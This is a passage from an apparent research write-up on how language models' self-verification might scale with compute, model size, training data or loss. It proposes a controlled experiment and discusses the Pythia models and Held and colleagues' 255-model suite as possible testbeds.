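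Self-checking might also depend on general ability rather than on compute itself. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* combined benchmark scores into a single measure of ability and found that it rises by 0.52 per tenfold increase in compute in Llama-2 and by 0.43 in Qwen-1.5. If self-checking simply followed this measure, Llama-2's slope for the relative gap should be about 1.2 times Qwen-1.5's. The fitted slopes differ by a factor of 2.3, but Llama-2's is too uncertain to rule out this explanation.

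Loss has weaknesses too. Patel and Han decided against using it because their models had learned from different datasets, and a model has an advantage on test text that resembles its training text. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out post-training. Lorica (2026) gives an example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Loss is therefore a better axis for base models than for the post-trained models that people use.

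A close fit between self-checking and loss would not identify a cause either, because loss is a result of training, unlike compute, which developers choose. If self-checking followed loss exactly, models would get better at checking their answers as they got better at predicting text, whatever produced the improvement.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

A controlled test needs models that vary independently in size, training tokens and data. Every model should judge the same set of answers, half of them right, written by several other models of different strength. This keeps the accuracy of the answers and the subtlety of the mistakes constant. Some of the questions should be new, or old ones with the numbers changed, to expose memorised answers.

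Each model should use several verification formats. It should also judge some answers that are obviously wrong, such as a blank or a reply to a different question. A model that accepts those can't follow the format, and its score on real mistakes says little about its judgement. Researchers would report the true positive rate, the false positive rate and AUROC separately, with intervals that reflect the limited number of both questions and models. They could then fit

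score = b₀ + b₁ log N + b₂ log D + an effect for each dataset.

The logarithm of compute is log 6 + log N + log D, so compute can be the whole explanation only if b₁ and b₂ are equal. The explanations predict different results:

| If this drives the improvement | The experiment should show |
|---|---|
| Compute | b₁ and b₂ equal, and no effect of the dataset |
| Size | b₁ well above b₂ |
| Quality or content of the data | Different scores at the same size and tokens |
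| General skill at prediction | No further effect of size, tokens or dataset once the fit includes loss |
| Instruction following | Small models fail on the obviously wrong answers too |
| Memorised test questions | Little or no improvement on new questions |

Two public sets of models come close to what this requires. Held and colleagues trained and released 255 models, 85 on each of three datasets, using between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOPs per model. At each level of compute, they trained models of several sizes and adjusted the number of training tokens to keep compute fixed. One dataset contains only openly licensed text, another contains filtered web pages, and the third mixes web pages with text rewritten by models. Researchers can therefore use this set to separate the effects of model size, number of tokens and dataset.

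The test's largest pretraining budget is 70 times smaller than that of Qwen-1.5 0.5B. That model gained nothing from checking its answers to word problems, so the test would need much easier tasks, such as short sums.

The verification format would also need care, because a trend can look erratic or smooth depending on how researchers read the answer from the model. Held and colleagues compared prompts for multiple-choice questions and found that scale explained 28% of the variation in loss when they scored only the letter of the answer, and 61% when they scored the letter together with the option's text. The best accuracy was almost the same (82.0% and 81.3%).

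Pythia reaches higher, to about 2.2 × 10²² FLOPs, and its developers saved copies of each model during training. Researchers can therefore compare models of different sizes at equal compute, such as the 1-billion-parameter model after 300 billion tokens and the 12-billion-parameter model after 25 billion, which both used 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* used Pythia because no other known public family had so many combinations of size and tokens, such a wide range of compute and a known token count for every copy. But all of Pythia's standard models were trained on the same collection of text, so researchers can't use them to test the effect of data. A copy saved partway through training may also perform worse than a model whose training was planned to end at that number of tokens. And since Pythia gained nothing from checking word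 problems, it too would need easier tasks.

Neither study measured how well models check their own answers. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* measured how often Pythia solves problems, and Held and colleagues studied academic knowledge, regional varieties of English and risky behaviours. It is unclear whether anyone has since used either set of models to test self-verification. Running the models would take little compute compared with training them, and both sets could be given the same fixed answers to check.
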